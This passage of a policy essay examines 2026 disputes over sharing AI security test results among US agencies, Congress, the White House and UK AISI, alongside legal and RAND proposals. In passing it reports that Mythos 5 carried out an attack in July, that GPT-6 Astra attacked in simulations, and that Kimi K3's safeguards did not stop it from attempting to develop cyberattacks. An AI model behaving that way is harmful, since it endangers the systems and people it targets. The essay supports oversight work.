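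The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share signs of a cyber threat, expired in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

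Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed sharing much but may have discouraged new organisations from joining in. This particularly affects AI laboratories, many of which are new to this kind of sharing. Daniel thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but he wanted Congress to add attacks such as distillation. Even an updated law would mainly protect information about attacks, not a laboratory's account of what its next model can do.

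Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete the data when they no longer need it. On paper, this is better than the patchwork of American rules, because it covers the recipient's computers as well as its employees' conduct. CISA's store of old chemical-plant data would have been hard to justify under the deletion rule.

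Article 78 of the AI Act is weaker on what happens after a leak. The Act sets fines for companies that break its rules, but no specific penalty for the Commission if it leaks their secrets. A laboratory could sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law and show that the leak caused its losses. Showing that a stolen training method caused losses could be nearly impossible, since a rival might have discovered the method on its own.

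### RAND's models for security standards

Because so many secrets leak from laboratories and their suppliers, some researchers want to set security standards for the companies. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security programmes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then designed three possible systems for AI and compared them with self-regulation.

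| Model | Who is covered | Main pressure to comply | Expected security | Burden on companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and limits on operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Loss of government business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that choose to join | Loss of the certificate and bad publicity | Medium to low | Low |
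| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody is required to take part | Market forces | Low | Low |

Under the first model, Congress would give an expanded CAISI the power to regulate laboratories' security. Developers of models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP would have to defend themselves against foreign states. NSA or CISA staff could try to break into their systems, and companies would report serious security incidents within 72 hours. In the report's example, fines for the worst failures start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, with a possible cap of 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach that cap, $400 million, after 78 days.

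The second model would be quicker to introduce because it needs new purchasing rules instead of a new law. But it works only while companies want government business and are allowed to have it. After the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, the threat of losing federal customers would have had little effect on the company.

In the third model, self-regulation, an industry body would write the standards and certify its members. Its engineers would understand the technology better than most officials, but Mitch and colleagues expect weaker standards because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. The government would offer help, such as warning laboratories about spies and, at a laboratory's request, testing its security by trying to break into its systems. Mitch and colleagues also recommend that Congress make the 2015 sharing law clearly cover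 AI laboratories.

I find the first model the most convincing for laboratories whose weights a foreign state would try hard to steal, because the other three let a careless company stay out. But it would also create a new risk, because the regulator would collect every major laboratory's security plan, vulnerability scan results and a record of how government hackers got in. The chemical-security programme, one of the seven that Mitch and colleagues studied, had gathered much the same information before the intrusion at CISA.

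A law based on this model should therefore hold the regulator to a security standard at least as strict as the laboratories'. It could leave the most sensitive plans at the companies, where inspectors would read them, and have the regulator keep only its conclusions. Outside specialists could also try to break into the regulator's systems each year and report the results to Congress.

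## Who else in government, abroad and in public gets the knowledge?

A test result is easier to keep secret when fewer people read it, but it is useful only if one of those readers can act on it. CAISI's testers cannot patch a hospital's network or object to an export, so somebody has to pass their findings on to other agencies, to allies or to the public. During 2026 the White House took closer control of sharing with all three.

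### From the testers to the White House

Findings can spread within the government through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group that CAISI oversees. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the group draws on the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, so a result about biological weapons can in principle reach people who understand biology without going to the White House first.

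The June executive order created a second route through the NSA, and CAISI's own route to the public was reportedly suspended a week later. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 9 *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The *Journal* linked the instruction to fears that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and working with other agencies.

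The pause has lasted longer than that explanation suggests. Officials finished the new framework in August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An unnamed Commerce Department official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

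The Associated Press then reported on November 8 that a White House office had recently begun informally supervising the centre. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the centre's officials had been asked to report there. The two may have been describing the same three people or a wider change.

Nearly everything known about this reporting line therefore comes from anonymous sources, though they spoke to different news organisations and their accounts are consistent. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The basic change is quite credible, but its motive is much less certain.

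Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The dispute over Fable 5 partly supports that explanation, because a tester working near the people deciding could have told them that afternoon what was worth checking.

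Less is also lost when information passes through fewer offices. If there is a one in five chance that the main caveat is lost each time one office briefs the next, the caveat survives three briefings about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), compared with 80 per cent of the time for one briefing.

But a single route is easier to block than two independent ones. Suppose an office with a political reason to bury a finding does so 30 per cent of the time. If the finding also travels by a second, independent route that is equally likely to be blocked, both routes fail only 9 per cent of the time. If both routes run through the same office, both fail 30 per cent of the time. Moving the officials shortened one route and stopping the public reports closed another, so the two changes together are more worrying than either alone.

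There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but outsiders would struggle to spot a change because they have no original text to compare with what officials say. The testers could easily guard against this by sending the same dated report to the White House and every agency in TRAINS at the same time. Officials could still ignore the report, but they could not rewrite it without the other agencies being able to tell.

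### Questions from Congress

Legislators from both parties have objected to the silence. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican Senator Ted Budd called the NSA's expertise critical and asked that CAISI work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

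In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). A week later, Representative Casar's office (2026) wrote to the Speaker of the House to request open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Such hearings would give legislators the companies' account of their models, but not the government's test results.

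The most detailed questions came from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China. On August 13 he asked Lutnick to justify the removal of two CAISI directors, the block on CAISI's reports and the disappearance of documents about its testing agreements, and he wanted a reply by September 1. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* dates the disappearance to May, when the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

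Khanna also made a narrower complaint, citing reports that CAISI's latest published evaluations did not cover whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". A shortage of staff might explain the omission. Fear of misuse cannot easily explain it, since a list of questions that a Chinese chatbot avoids gives away no American trade secret and would not help a hacker.

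Members of Congress used open letters to ask for basic facts, such as why an agency had stopped publishing. They probably would not have needed to ask in public if officials had been briefing them properly, though open letters are partly publicity and the members may have known more than they revealed.

### Britain is told to wait

On September 24, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), in the London newspaper City AM, quotes an unnamed senior American official as saying that Washington wanted to be sure its own systems were secure first. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next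 day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

By then, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. It said publicly that only certain American organisations could use it, and that it was working with the government to widen access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interprets the request as also covering Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22.

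The official's first reason is fair. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, each additional holder is another possible source of a leak, and a government will want to repair its own networks before one happens. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is harder to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested before its release that same month, unless American testers had already finished with it.

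The delay could also hurt the United States. UK AISI had seen Mythos 5's July attack firsthand, so it was well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 behaved any better. Without its help, American officials had to rely on Anthropic and on their own agencies, including CAISI, which had a much smaller budget than UK AISI.

Testing in sequence need not take long. The June order gives the US government up to 30 days with a model, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so the British could follow without delaying anyone if the Americans finished by day 26. If the Americans used all 30 days, the British would start when the trusted partners did, or after the public launch. UK AISI can buy access to a launched model like any other customer, but by then it is too late to get a flaw fixed before customers encounter it. It might also not get the version with its safeguards switched off.

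The White House dropped the request within weeks. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), cites an October 11 *Telegraph* report that developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which also draws on the *Telegraph*, adds that the decision covered Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

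A month later, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. This is the best evidence that access resumed, though it confirms it only for OpenAI. The public learned of both the request and the reversal from the press, 17 days apart. Neither seems to rest on a published rule, so the White House could make the same request again just as quickly.

Britain can get some knowledge without American permission. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to tighten a cybersecurity bill so that operators of critical infrastructure would have to report AI-related security breaches. But those reports would describe attacks that had already happened, and could not replace examining the next model.

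### Sorting information by trust

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a more orderly way to choose what the British and American institutes should tell the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that first met in November 2024. Its members promised to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which left each institute to decide what to share.

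Thurnherr asks two questions about any information that would be useful to share. Could it include sensitive company property? And if it leaked, could it help somebody build more capable AI or harm national security? If both answers are no, the institute shares it by default. If either answer is yes, the institute keeps it from the network, though it may still tell a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

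| Tier | What belongs in it | A case from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an incident | None of the disputes |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, forecasts, detailed testing methods, test results shared after release | UK AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| "High Trust" | Access to unreleased models and results shared before release, cyber incidents at laboratories, weights and algorithmic secrets | Mythos 5.1, and the encryption weaknesses |

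The United States shared the encryption weaknesses with Britain through classified channels, as Thurnherr suggests for the top tier. The proposal for the middle tier now looks a little cautious, since UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra once the model was out, rather than sharing them only with other institutes. Thurnherr does note that the level of detail matters and that future work should split these broad categories. For example, an institute can safely publish a success rate but not a working attack, though both count as "results".

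The events of September fit less well. Thurnherr treats the British and American institutes as insiders who decide what to tell everybody else, but the White House treated Britain as an outsider. A White House office asked the companies, and neither institute made the decision, so even a sensible rule for institutes would not have applied.

The proposal also does not address timing, which was the main issue in September. Washington wanted to see the models first, but did not object to Britain seeing them later. Adding a third question, about when the information will become safer to share, would deal with this. The American and British governments could agree that UK AISI gets a model ten days after CAISSI does, or as soon as CAISSI finishes, whichever comes first.

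One of Thurnherr's lesser warnings supports giving Britain access. If institutes share so much that they stop repeating each other's work, one institute's mistake can spread to all of them. Two institutes that test the same model separately will waste some effort, but they are more likely to catch an error.

### What London publishes and Washington withholds

UK AISI publishes unwelcome findings about named American models, including GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations and GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range. It has also disclosed its own mistakes, such as the flaws in that range and the accident in July.

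CAISI used to publish assessments too. In 2024 it issued joint findings with the British institute on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks. It stopped publishing almost entirely in June, though Khanna cites a July assessment on NIST's website in which the two institutes found that the safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Americans who want a government assessment of OpenAI's best model now have to read the British one.

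There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. Thurnherr points out that a leaked result can steer a rival or criminal towards a line of research they would not otherwise have thought promising, and that the methods for drawing out a dangerous ability also help people misuse it. Publishing a poor result just before a share listing could also cost a laboratory a great deal of money, and might lead it to leave the voluntary testing programme.

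These reasons for secrecy are strong for attack methods, unrepaired flaws and unreleased models. They are much weaker for the overall score of a model already on sale, since a capable attacker can open an account and test the model. Britain faces the same danger of misuse and still publishes scores.

Publication also lets outsiders check the work. UK AISI disclosed the flaws in its test network, so sceptics can decide how far to discount the result. A confidential report with the same flaws might go unchallenged, particularly if its few readers were not engineers. Legislators also need published results to judge whether a testing centre deserves more money or whether a voluntary scheme is working.

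The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison is a better argument for publishing scores than for publishing methods, because a detailed hacking result could help an attacker, while crash data help drivers choose a car and do not help anyone cause a crash.

### Summaries, delays and closed sessions

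A short public summary would avoid most of the harm. For each model, it could give the version and dates of the test, the fields covered, an overall rating, and whether the developer had fixed the flaws testers found. The tasks, prompts and attack methods would stay secret. Intelligence agencies already do something similar with the tear line in classified reports.

Whoever writes the summary can still choose what to stress. A fixed format would help, because an empty box for "flaws not yet fixed" is harder to overlook than a missing sentence. It would also help if the testers wrote the summary and other officials could remove nothing except classified or commercial details.

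A long delay before publication makes more sense for flaws that a developer can repair than for warnings about what models can do. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and testing institutes could do the same with jailbreaks. But open-weight models catch up at hacking in four to seven months, so delaying a warning by 90 days would leave defenders one to four months to prepare, and delaying it by six months might leave them none. UK AISI published its GPT-6.2 Astra results 18 days after it finished testing.

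Closed sessions can give legislators the details that a summary leaves out. Members of Congress do not need security clearances to hear classified information, although their staff do. The intelligence committees already oversee the NSA behind closed doors. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose oversight committees deal with classified evidence much less often, so the legislators who know most about the NSA's tests may not be the ones who oversee CAISI. A joint closed session of these committees would fix that. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee hears secret evidence from the intelligence agencies and publishes reports with the sensitive parts removed.

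A legislator who learns something alarming in a closed session cannot repeat it in a debate or explain it to voters. An administration could use one to keep a critic quiet. Closed sessions would therefore work best alongside public summaries. Committee members who had read the full report could tell the public whether the summary was fair without revealing the rest of the report.
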